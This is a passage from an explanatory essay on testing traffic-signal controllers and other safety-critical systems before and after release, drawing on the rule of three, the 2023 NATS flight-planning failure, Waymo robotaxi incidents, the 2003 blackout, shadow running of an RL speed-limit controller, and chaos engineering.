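Varying the assumptions in this way is called sensitivity testing, and it should cover controller settings as well as traffic behaviour. In *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026), changing the maximum green time on one simulated network reversed the ranking of a form of actuated control and the original fixed plan. Shortening the fixed plan's cycle also removed much of the apparent advantage of responsive control. A researcher who had tried only one setting for each could have reported that either was clearly better, depending on the settings chosen.

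Other people need to be able to repeat the tests. The same study published summaries of all 240 runs but reports that no complete version of the software that produced them was kept. Others can check its calculations but may be unable to reproduce the simulated traffic exactly.

Validation data should come from a different kind of day than the calibration data, and preferably from someone other than the modeller. A model calibrated on data from Monday to Thursday will probably do well on an ordinary Friday, but that is little evidence that it can predict the effects of a blocked lane. A Friday when roadworks closed a lane is a much harder test. If the model predicts that day's queues to within 10 per cent, the city has evidence that it can predict the effects of similar closures on that road, but no evidence that it can predict the effects of a blackout.

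## What testing before release cannot show

A city tests a signal controller for a few weeks or months and then uses it for years. The argument for continuing to test it after release has four premises:

1. Rare failures take more hours of operation to appear than tests supply.
2. Nobody can list every scenario in advance.
3. The system and its surroundings change after the test.
4. The controller alters the traffic it was tested on, because drivers respond to it.

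The premises strongly support the claim that a controller can pass every test and still bring a city to a halt, but they give less support to the claim that more testing is the best remedy.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester who has seen no failures can work out how high the rate would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

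$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is $3/n$. Three thousand failure-free hours therefore rule out, at that level of confidence, a rate above one failure per 1,000 hours. Ruling out a rate above one per million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years at a single junction. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

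In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than the American average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Fleets have grown since then. By December 2025 Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and 2,500 cars driving at the same pace as RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover 275 million in six months. But a robotaxi company drives most of its driverless miles after it opens its service to the public, so those miles can't inform the decision to open it.

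Hours from many signals can be added together in the same way. Five hundred junctions with the same controller run for a combined 12,000 hours a day and reach 3 million in 250 days. This works only if the junctions fail independently. Suppose the software has a fault that appears when the clocks go forward. All 500 junctions go through the clock change at the same time, so a year of operation tests for the fault only once.

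For a city-wide cascade, the whole city counts as one sample, so its 250 days without a collapse provide only 6,000 hours of evidence. That is enough to rule out a rate higher than one collapse every 2,000 hours, or roughly every 12 weeks. To rule out more than one collapse per decade, a city would need 30 years without one. Records from other cities would help only if their streets, traffic and software were similar.

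Running more simulations can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody put into the simulator. For failures that the simulator can reproduce, though, long tests are practical. At one minute of computing per simulated hour, 1,000 computers can simulate 3 million hours in about two days, and importance sampling can reduce the work much further.

### The flight plan that stopped two systems

On 28 August 2023, one valid but unusual flight plan shut down automatic flight plan processing at NATS, the company that controls en route air traffic over the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, set up an independent panel to investigate. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened step by step.

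The flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, complied fully with international rules. NATS' software had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point and then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates and accepted the third, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. In the original plan, however, DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

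The software treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down to keep false information from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup system took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff then entered plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual rate of about 800 an hour in a busy period.

Restarting the system didn't help, because the plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped it each time. More than four hours after the first shutdown, NATS contacted the manufacturer, whose engineers took about half an hour to find a way to set the plan aside. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimated the total cost at around £75 million to £100 million.

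The system had processed more than 15 million plans without this problem. By the rule of three, that record rules out only failure rates above one in 5 million plans. The system had handled about 8,300 plans a day since it entered service in September 2018, so a rate of one in 5 million would mean a shutdown about every 20 months.

A simple test of the backup would probably also have been reassuring. The backup was designed mainly to cover hardware failures, and it had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room. If testers had cut power to the main system on an ordinary day, the backup should have taken over without trouble.

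NATS argues in its own investigation that nobody could reasonably have tested for this case, because six attributes of the plan had to coincide and there were too many combinations to try. If flight plans had 40 attributes that could each be present or absent, about a trillion combinations would be possible. But testers who knew which six attributes mattered could cover every combination of them with 64 tests.

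NATS already knew about part of the danger and had specified in its design document how the manufacturer should handle duplicate waypoints, but the programmers accidentally left that rule out of the code. The CAA's panel would have expected tests to catch the omission. NATS acknowledges that not all of the document's detailed steps became formal requirements, and testers normally derive their test cases from the requirements. The failure is therefore better evidence that testers miss faults in practice than that they could not have caught this one.

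### The stranded cars of 4 July 2026

The robotaxis that ran out of charge in San Francisco are a better example of an open set of scenarios, because each condition was ordinary on its own. Crowds had come to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed. Waymo told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that unplanned road closures added to the congestion. Many people also lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and that the jam trapped the city's shuttle buses.

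The jam drained the cars' batteries, and the dead cars lengthened the jam. This delayed the tow trucks, which city officials said took hours to reach the disabled cars because they had to get through the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

If a stationary car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), a car that enters a traffic jam with 6 kilowatt-hours left in its battery will run out after two hours. A test with a 30-minute jam would not reveal this. One driver in the Presidio said he was stuck for two hours.

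Earlier events had not revealed the problem either. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company had successfully supported other major events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Those events didn't combine a long jam, low batteries and blocked tow trucks in the same way.

### Better hazard analysis and narrower limits

Arguably, a competent analyst would have asked what happens to an electric car in a three-hour jam. Analysts can also start from the effect instead of the cause, as Ford did when it calculated the effect of losing a supplier, whether to fire or flood. A robotaxi company could ask what would happen if every car in one district stood still for three hours. This scenario covers fireworks, blackouts, burst water mains and causes nobody has thought of.

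This strong objection makes the set of scenarios much less open-ended than it first appears, but it works best for parts that stop working. A part that keeps running can do the wrong thing in far more ways. For example, a car may drive into a flooded street, or a flight-planning system may confuse France with North Dakota.

Another answer is to narrow the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run. In October 2026 San Francisco barred robotaxis from its northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days of Fleet Week, a naval celebration that draws large crowds. Human-driven taxis and ride-hailing cars could still enter. The restriction was easy to plan because the city knew the dates and the place in advance.

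Operators can't know in advance when a blackout will happen. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. These zones should keep more cars from arriving, but a car with a dead battery in a blocked lane can't leave. A car also has to recognise when it has reached the edge of its operating domain, and Waymo's cars have sometimes failed to recognise closed roads. Some systems can't narrow their domain much. For example, if NATS refused every unusual but valid flight plan, it would turn away flights it exists to serve.

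### When the system or its surroundings change

After the December 2025 blackout, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation rule, which dated from its early deployment, to match its "current scale". A rule like this can become dangerous as the fleet grows, even if the code doesn't change. Staff who can answer 240 requests an hour can handle 300 cars that each send one every two hours, but not 800. A test with 300 cars would correctly show that the staff could keep up, but that result wouldn't apply to the larger fleet.

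Operators should retest after each change, but a new version of the software has no record of its own, so the count of failure-free hours starts again. If a city updates its 500 junctions every month, each version runs for only 365,000 hours in total. If there are no failures in that time, the city can rule out a failure rate above one per 122,000 hours, which is about eight times weaker than one per million. Engineers can often reasonably argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small update, but they then need a way to show that the update is small in the respects that matter.

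Passing a retest also doesn't guarantee that the problem is gone. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars had 13 reported incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). Waymo stopped offering freeway trips, worked on the fault and began restoring them on 29 July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

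In November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's view that the new incidents came after corrective actions for the earlier ones.

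Waymo's problems with flooded streets followed a similar pattern. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and issued a software update after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during heavy rain after cars had stopped at flooded junctions.

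These cases show that fixes can fail on the street, but they don't show whether a better retest would have caught the failures. A few incidents also don't show that the cars are getting worse overall. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. A crash rate can fall while one problem keeps returning, because a car meets far more ordinary streets than construction closures.

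Retesting also depends on someone noticing the change. A signal engineer knows when the software is updated but may not hear that a navigation app has started sending drivers down a side street, or that a delivery company has opened a depot nearby.

### Drivers who respond to the controller

Sometimes the controller itself causes the change. Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour can choose between two routes into a city centre, A and B. Each route takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour that use it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 minutes. Engineers then test a new controller that saves 4 minutes on route A. With 1,000 cars an hour on that route, the trip takes 16 minutes, and the controller passes.

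Once the controller is in use, drivers switch to route A until the two routes take equally long. Route A then carries 1,200 cars an hour and route B carries 800, and both take 18 minutes. The controller has still saved everyone time, but it now handles 20 per cent more traffic than in the test. If the road beyond can take only 1,100 cars an hour, a queue on it grows by 100 cars an hour. If that road holds 40 cars, it is full after 24 minutes and the queue starts to block the junction.

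A modeller can include this response, as Xiang and colleagues did by letting simulated drivers change their routes and departure times. A more cautious tester can also run the controller with 1,200 and 1,400 cars an hour, which removes the need to predict the response exactly. The objection therefore succeeds for route choice, and this premise adds less to the argument than the other three.

Testing before release shows less when a new technology produces behaviour for which no data exist. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop for them may step into the road more often. The robotaxis also become part of one another's traffic, a situation that a company misses if it tests each car only among human drivers. A passenger told ABC7 San Francisco that on 4 July she saw "just a row of Waymos" and no ordinary cars. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that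 when Waymos travel in a line and the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest become "paperweights" and block the road.

### Perrow, Leveson and safer design

Even if all four premises are true, a city may do better to change the system than to keep testing it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Complex interactions are those that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last with too little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow wanted society to abandon some technologies, such as nuclear power, and to make others simpler or more loosely coupled. He was sceptical of adding more safety devices because they can create new interactions.

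Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is more optimistic. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents can happen even when every part works to specification, so making each part more reliable isn't enough. She argues that engineers should decide which conditions the whole system must never enter and design it to stay out of them. Her method of hazard analysis checks each command for ways it could cause harm, for instance by coming too late. Engineers who applied it to Waymo would consider the harm that late answers from remote assistants could cause, without having to predict a substation fire.

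The UK failure supports both to some extent. The main and backup systems failed within 20 seconds because they were tightly coupled by the same software and queue. Looser coupling elsewhere protected people, because the air traffic controllers' own system stored flight data for the next four hours, so NATS could keep aircraft safe while it gradually reduced traffic. The first restrictions took effect at 11 a.m., about two and a half hours after the shutdown. The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting from the failure.

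The manufacturer conceded in hindsight that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. The backup could then have continued processing the other plans. NATS defended the shutdown, saying the software couldn't tell whether one plan was faulty or many. Running different software on the backup would also have helped. NATS does this for radar and radio, but it cited cost as the main obstacle to doing so for flight plans.

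NATS also estimated the cost of replacing most of the automatic processing with people. About 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could provide 80 per cent of its capacity. Even if they prevented the entire loss of £75 million to £100 million, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened more often than once every seven to nine years. The clean record could not show whether failures would be that frequent, since it was compatible with one every 20 months or none in a century. NATS warned that so much manual entry would also introduce dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that the expense was not justified.

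Looser coupling may be cheaper for robotaxis. A company could limit the number of cars per remote assistant, take cars out of service while they still have enough charge for three hours in a queue, and suspend service automatically when the wait for an answer passes five minutes. After the December blackout, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having issues. He called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars.

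These measures protect against causes that nobody has listed, which is a good reason to fund them before another million simulated hours. They have drawbacks, since idle cars earn nothing and spare road space delays someone else. They also need testing. NATS' automatic shutdown was a safeguard, and it worked as designed when it cut off the country's flight plans. A rule that suspends a robotaxi service could likewise strand passengers, or stop hundreds of cars in the street if it doesn't specify where the cars should go.

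### Evidence that comes too late

Some evidence comes only from operating a system, and getting it can harm people. People in San Francisco learned how badly Waymo's confirmation rule worked at scale when stranded cars blocked streets and delayed an ambulance. NATS permanently fixed its software within 21 days, but passengers had already missed their flights.

Continued operation doesn't solve the problem of rare city-wide failures either. A city that just watches its controller still has one sample, and it can't measure the failure rate directly without letting failures happen. It can learn sooner from smaller events that share a cause with larger ones, such as the trouble with Waymo's hotline in June 2025, six months before the blackout. To improve on this, tests during operation have to provoke small failures deliberately, when staff are ready to stop them.

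## Testing while the system is in operation

Tests on a running system range from reading its data to deliberately breaking part of it. Some faults, like the one in Waymo's confirmation rule, appear only at full scale, so operators need these tests even after thorough simulation. It makes sense to start with tests that cannot affect the public and use riskier ones only for failures that the safer ones cannot find.

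### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new controller receives live data, and a computer records the controller's decisions without carrying them out. The old controller continues to manage traffic.

Most RL controllers for traffic have run only in simulation, but one has been deployed near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how the team trained it to set speed limits on electronic signs, so that drivers slow down before they reach a jam. The controller ran in shadow mode on live data from 1 January to 8 March 2024, then took control of 67 sign locations along 17 miles of Interstate 24. The team used the shadow results to refine the rules around the neural network.

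Shadow running is good at exposing individual bad decisions. For example, local rules on Interstate 24 forbid a sequence such as 30, 60, 50 miles an hour because it would encourage drivers to speed up and then brake again. A program can check every recorded decision against such a rule. The data also includes many common problems. Zhang and colleagues counted 546 unexpected jams between 1 January and 20 June, about three a day, so the shadow period probably included around 200.

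However, shadow testing will not reveal a cascade caused by the new controller, because the controller's decisions never change the traffic. Suppose the new controller would send two cars too many in each cycle onto a road with room for 26. If it were in control, it would fill the road in 13 cycles. In shadow mode, the old controller doesn't send those extra cars, so the new controller receives data showing a clear road in every cycle, and each of its 13 decisions looks like a trivial error.

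*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple score for shadow decisions in communication networks, which also works for signals:

$$\Delta = \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{new}}) - \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{live}})$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{live}}$ are the two controllers' choices, and $\hat{C}$ is a predicted cost. If the predicted total delay is 42 minutes for the new controller's choice and 50 for the live one's, the score is −8, which favours the new controller. The textbook recommends continuing until the score is stable across traffic conditions and link failures, but the city can't schedule link failures. A stable score also doesn't show that the new controller is better, since one that always scores +8 is consistently worse than the live one.

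To see further ahead, a tester can copy the current state of the streets into a simulator every few minutes and let the new controller run there for half an hour. The controller's decisions then change the simulated traffic, so the tester can see a road filling up, as long as the simulator is credible.

### Swapping the roles

After the RL controller took over on Interstate 24, Zhang and colleagues kept the old rule-based algorithm running in shadow mode, without control of the signs, and compared the two on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever traffic dropped below 30 miles an hour between two signs, the upstream sign should have shown 30. It did so 88.6 per cent of the time under the RL controller and would have done so 74.4 per cent of the time under the old algorithm. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6 per cent for the RL controller and 1.7 per cent for the old algorithm.

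Only the RL controller's signs affected drivers, so the old algorithm was responding to traffic that the RL controller had already shaped. This probably biased the comparison only slightly, because the team expected few drivers to obey the signs and assumed in training that only 5 per cent would. The same comparison would be much less reliable for traffic signals, which nearly all drivers obey.

The source of the data made a bigger difference. The controller's success rate was 98.0 per cent when measured with the roadside radar that feeds it, but 88.6 per cent when measured with a separate set of cameras that track individual vehicles. A shadow test that scores a controller on its own sensor data can therefore considerably overstate its performance.

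### Contingency analysis in power grids

Shadow running has to wait for something to go wrong. Grid operators don't wait. In contingency analysis, a program repeatedly computes, from the current state of a network, what would happen if each element failed next. The loop has five steps:

1. Estimate the current state. Sensors cover only part of the grid, so a program called a state estimator combines their readings with a mathematical model to calculate voltages and flows everywhere.
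2. Remove one element, such as a line or a generator, from the model.
3. Calculate the new flows.
4. Flag any line that would be overloaded and any voltage outside its limits.
5. Restore the element, remove the next one, and start again from fresh data within minutes.

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts into a city, 300 each, and each can safely carry 400. If one failed, the other two would carry 450 each, so the program flags the danger while all three lines still work. The operator can start a power station inside the city to reduce the flow to 800. If a line then fails, the other two carry 400 each and stay within their limit. But losing one of those would put 800 on the last line, so the operator has to reduce the flow again, to 400, before that happens.

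Engineers call a grid N-1 secure if it can lose any one element without overloading another. Checking this for 1,000 elements takes 1,000 calculations. Checking every pair takes 1,000 × 999 / 2, or 499,500. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, for example, the single failures would take 100 seconds and the pairs almost 14 hours. At that speed, one computer could repeat the single-failure check as grid conditions change, but engineers would have to choose which pairs to study.

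*Transmission Operations*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid, requires each transmission operator to ensure that a "Real-time Assessment" takes place at least once every 30 minutes. Ontario has enforced the current version, TOP-001-6, since 1 April 2024 (IESO, *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026*, 2026). *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists no new or upcoming standard that replaces it as of 27 August 2026.

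The assessment covers both present conditions and those that would follow a failure, but the rule doesn't require software to do it. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes it as a human judgement based on the software's results and other information. If the software fails, someone still has to make that judgement within the 30 minutes. NERC's *Real Time Assessments*, written for an earlier version of the rule, gives examples of how to do so when the contingency analysis software, or even the whole energy management system, is unavailable.

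### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. A regional coordinator, MISO, was responsible for monitoring that grid and others nearby. The table shows what happened in the two control rooms that afternoon, based on the official timeline in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

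| Time | MISO | FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The state estimator gives a bad result. An analyst switches off its automatic five-minute trigger to find the fault. | |
| 13:07 | The analysis works again when run by hand. The analyst forgets to switch the trigger back on and goes to lunch. | |
| 14:14 | | The last valid alarm arrives. |
| 14:40 | Staff discover that the trigger is off and restore it, but the estimator fails again because its model still includes a line that failed at 14:02. | |
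| 14:41 | | The server that runs the alarms fails. |
| 14:54 | | The backup server fails. |
| 15:05 | | The first major line fails. |
| 15:32 | | The second fails. |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works again, run by hand. | The third fails. |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are dead. |
| 16:04 | The tools are back in automatic operation. | |
| 16:06 | | A heavily overloaded line fails and the cascade spreads beyond Ohio. |

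The first three lines to fail touched overgrown trees while carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, so an overload alarm would not have predicted any of these failures. Contingency analysis does not need to predict why a line will fail. The Task Force's simulations show that after the first line failed, the loss of certain other elements would have pushed lines beyond their emergency ratings. Operators with that result would have had 26 minutes to act before the next line failed. The current minimum of one assessment every 30 minutes would not guarantee an assessment in that time, whereas assessments every five minutes would run five times.

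FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis. Its operators relied on alarms and received no warning when the alarms stopped working. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the failure. Until then, they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. When a neighbouring utility called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, the FirstEnergy operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report.

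The backup failed for much the same reason as the one at NATS. The alarm program had stalled, and FirstEnergy's system moved it to the backup server in its stalled state. IT staff received automatic messages about both servers but didn't tell the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server and confirmed that its programs were running, but they did not check with the operators, who were still receiving no alarms.

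Better tools alone might not have prevented the blackout. By about 15:46, the only remaining chance was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, had found nine double failures that would probably cause a voltage collapse across north-east Ohio, and told FirstEnergy at a meeting in May, months before the blackout. According to notes from the meeting, neither company could identify a change that would control the flows that summer. FirstEnergy's own summer study dealt mainly with single failures.

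### The same loop for roads

A digital twin makes contingency analysis possible for traffic. The twin uses data from detectors, cameras and phones to estimate how many cars are on each road. A program then blocks one lane or turns off one signal in the twin, simulates the next half hour, and flags the case if a queue would reach another junction. It then undoes that fault and tests the next one.

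If each simulated hour takes one minute of computing, a half-hour case takes 30 seconds. Testing the failure of 500 junctions one at a time takes just over four hours on one computer, or five minutes on 50. Testing all 124,750 pairs in five minutes would require nearly 12,500 computers, so a city would do better to test groups of junctions with a likely common cause of failure, such as all those powered by one substation.

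The first step is different for roads than for grids. "The bulk power system has no memory," the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force writes, because only the present loads and voltages matter. On a road, the queue left over from the last ten minutes matters too. In the earlier example, the 150-metre road fills in eight minutes when it starts empty, but in three when it already holds 25 of its 40 cars. A twin that included the flows but not the queues would get the filling time badly wrong.

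Three minutes is also too short for a five-minute loop to find a remedy once a blockage begins, so the program has to prepare one beforehand, such as a signal plan that shortens the green light upstream. Holding traffic back all the time, as grid operators limit flows in advance, would delay drivers every day to guard against a blockage that may happen twice a year. The precaution is also less necessary on roads, because a full road does not disconnect itself as an overloaded power line does.

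The Tees Valley's digital twin is in operation and forecasts congestion. For contingency analysis, it would also have to predict what would happen if a particular junction failed. The Interstate 24 system also runs daily, but its controller only reacts to measured traffic.

Other work is still at the demonstration stage, such as PNNL's simulations of Seattle's motorways and Li and colleagues' nine-hour hardware run. These demonstrations can show that the calculation is fast enough, but not that the digital twin stays accurate when a detector breaks outside working hours, or that anyone is on duty to use the result.

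### Staged release

After shadow running, a city can use a new controller at a few junctions and add more if it performs well. Testing at five junctions scattered across the city will reveal faults in how the controller handles single junctions, but only testing at neighbouring junctions can reveal spillback between them. A sensible first stage is therefore a short corridor with room for queues at both ends.

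Expanding a system in large steps can push it past its limit before any problems show. The remote assistants who could keep up with 300 robotaxis but not 800 could also handle 400, so a company that went from 400 to 800 in one step would go straight from good service to a growing backlog. A company that tracks how busy its staff are, not just how long cars wait, can predict this before adding the cars.

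All 67 sign controllers on Interstate 24 went live on the same day. Zhang and colleagues relied on ordinary programs to correct the neural network's output, for example when it exceeded the legal limit or strayed too far from actual traffic speeds. They report that the programs left up to 98 per cent of the network's decisions unchanged, but that figure excludes signs with a lower maximum limit, where corrections were routine. Even without those signs, the programs intervened most when traffic was heaviest, overriding 13.5 per cent of eastbound decisions at peak hours. Switching on every controller at once is easier to defend for speed limits than for traffic signals, because a bad speed limit cannot block a junction.

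A staged release also allows a comparison with places that don't have the new controller yet. The crash figures from Interstate 24 show why this is useful. Zhang and colleagues report that variable speed limits reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent. They apparently got this figure by adding a 14 per cent fall when the signs were showing reduced limits to a 12 per cent rise when they were not. But their "after" year began in June 2023, and the old algorithm ran the signs for more than eight of the twelve months. The figures may provide some evidence about variable speed limits, but they provide very little about RL. In a city, the comparison junctions would have to be far enough away that queues and diverted drivers don't reach them.

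### Live fault injection

Engineers of large internet services deliberately break parts of a system while customers are using it, a practice called chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) defines it as fault injection "in production", meaning in the live system. The advantage is that the live system has the full size and real inputs that a test copy usually lacks. The risks include corrupted data, worse service and financial loss.

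An experiment starts from a stated normal condition, which engineers should define in measurable quantities, according to *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) reports that engineers at Netflix use the number of videos customers start per second, which reflects what customers experience rather than what happens inside one server. They then predict how a fault will affect that number.

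Suppose customers normally start 1,000 videos a second on 200 identical servers. Engineers predict that shutting down one server will reduce that rate by at most 1 per cent. They shut it down, and each of the other 199 takes on about half a per cent more work. If the rate drops below 990 a second, a program ends the experiment and restarts the server. The 2024 review *Chaos Engineering* lists such automatic abort thresholds among the standard safeguards, along with a way to restore normal operation and a limit on which parts of the system the fault can affect.

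The website Principles of Chaos Engineering "strongly prefers" running these experiments on live user traffic, because systems behave differently depending on their surroundings and load. It also accepts some short-term harm to customers, which is tolerable when the harm is a video that starts late.

On roads, the method runs into three problems. First, a junction has no identical copies, so its 900 cars an hour can't move to 199 others. Second, aborting the test doesn't undo its effects. If a test restricts the exit from the 150-metre road for eight minutes, 40 cars are waiting when it ends. With 900 cars an hour still arriving and 1,000 now able to leave, the queue takes another 24 minutes to clear. The abort rule would have to stop the test much earlier, for instance when 15 cars are waiting, a queue that takes three minutes to build up and nine to clear. Third, the queue may delay an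 ambulance.

A test can even cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* points out that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 began with an attempt to verify a backup power source for the coolant pumps.

Chaos engineering does suit some parts of traffic control well, though, because they are replicated computer services, such as a delivery dispatcher's servers and the data links into a control centre. NERC already requires something similar of power companies, which must test the backup data links of their main control centres at least every 90 days and begin repairs within two hours if a test fails.

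### Planned outages and fallback drills

To test the streets themselves, a city can use signal outages that it has to schedule anyway. When a crew needs to switch off a signal for maintenance, engineers can predict the queues, set a limit at which a police officer takes over, and compare the prediction with what happens. The measurement adds no risk to the public, and the result helps validate the digital twin.

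In a fallback drill, staff switch to the fallback mode while everything works. A city might run one corridor on its fixed plan for an hour on a Sunday morning. This can reveal a junction that does not respond to the command, a plan that nobody has updated for five years, or a shift on which nobody knows how to switch back. A Sunday morning drill cannot show how the fixed plan performs in the evening peak, so engineers have to estimate that in a simulator or repeat the drill at gradually busier times.

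Grid operators provide a model for the written procedure. ReliabilityFirst's *Real time Assessments* (2021) advises them to assign roles, to train and drill, and to decide in advance when to switch to an alternative method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes without their usual tools. T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments* reports that a review of nine grid operators found them prepared for limited impairments of their tools or data. Drills should also include the loss of the backup, because FirstEnergy's loss of both servers was more than a limited impairment.

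A robotaxi company could test its assistance centre with parked cars. If 200 cars in a depot request help within ten minutes, staff who can handle 240 requests an hour will answer 40 in that time, leaving 160 cars waiting. Nobody on the street is affected if a separate team handles the real requests. The company would learn how staff choose which car to help first and whether its hotline still works when staff are busy.

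Drills in which staff only cut the power to the main system are too easy, since the backups at FirstEnergy and NATS failed only after taking over. Testers should also send a harmful input to both the main and backup machines, using a copy of the system that has no connection to the live one.

### What an alarm must trigger

Monitoring helps only if it leads to action in time. In 2003, MISO's alarms registered the failures at FirstEnergy, but each alarm identified a switch, operators had to look up which line the switch belonged to, and they missed the alarms. A useful traffic alarm would go to a particular person and show the road, the estimated minutes until the queue reaches the next junction, and the action to take.

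False alarms quickly use up staff time. A check every five minutes makes 288 checks a day at each junction, or 144,000 at 500 junctions. If 1 per cent give a false alarm, staff receive 1,440 a day, one every minute. If each takes three minutes to investigate, that makes 72 hours of work a day, enough to keep three people busy around the clock. If the city also has five real faults a day, only one alarm in 289 is real, and operators will soon stop taking them seriously.

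Requiring two abnormal checks in a row reduces the false alarms to about 14 a day if the errors are independent. About one alarm in four is then real. The errors are often not independent, because a broken detector gives the same wrong reading five minutes later, so the actual number of false alarms will be higher. The second check also delays the alarm until between five and ten minutes after the fault begins, and the 150-metre road can fill in eight minutes.

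A city can resolve this by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. After one abnormal check, the software makes a small, reversible change, such as shortening the upstream green by a few seconds. False alarms would cause about three such changes a day at each junction, which hardly anyone would notice. After a second abnormal check, the software switches to the fixed plan and calls an operator. At the Tempe junction in Al Rafi and colleagues' benchmark, switching to a fixed plan was worthwhile once the chance of a severe detector failure exceeded about 10 per cent. The chance that an alarm is real is one in 289 after the first check and one in four after the second, so by that standard only the second justifies the switch.

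When control passes from the RL controller to the fixed plan, neighbouring junctions that share a cycle should switch together, or their greens will no longer line up. The fixed plan should then run for a minimum time, say 30 minutes, so that the junctions don't keep switching back and forth. The decision to return to the RL controller should be based on data from sources other than its own detectors.

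People are usually too slow to make the first response. On Interstate 24, the traffic centre's database recorded unexpected jams an average of more than nine minutes after they began, while the RL controller reacted in under a minute. The old rule-based algorithm took a little over two minutes, so most of the gain comes from automation rather than RL. Staff may also have known about some jams before entering them in the database. Some staff now treat an unusual speed limit as an alarm and check nearby cameras to see what has happened.

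In a crisis, real alarms arrive together. If 40 signals go dark and each disturbs three neighbouring signals, 160 alarms arrive almost at once. If each alarm takes three minutes to handle, four operators need two hours to work through them. The software should therefore combine alarms that probably share a cause, such as a power cut in a district, into one. If more alarms are waiting than staff can handle in ten minutes, the software should apply the prepared fallback without waiting for approval.

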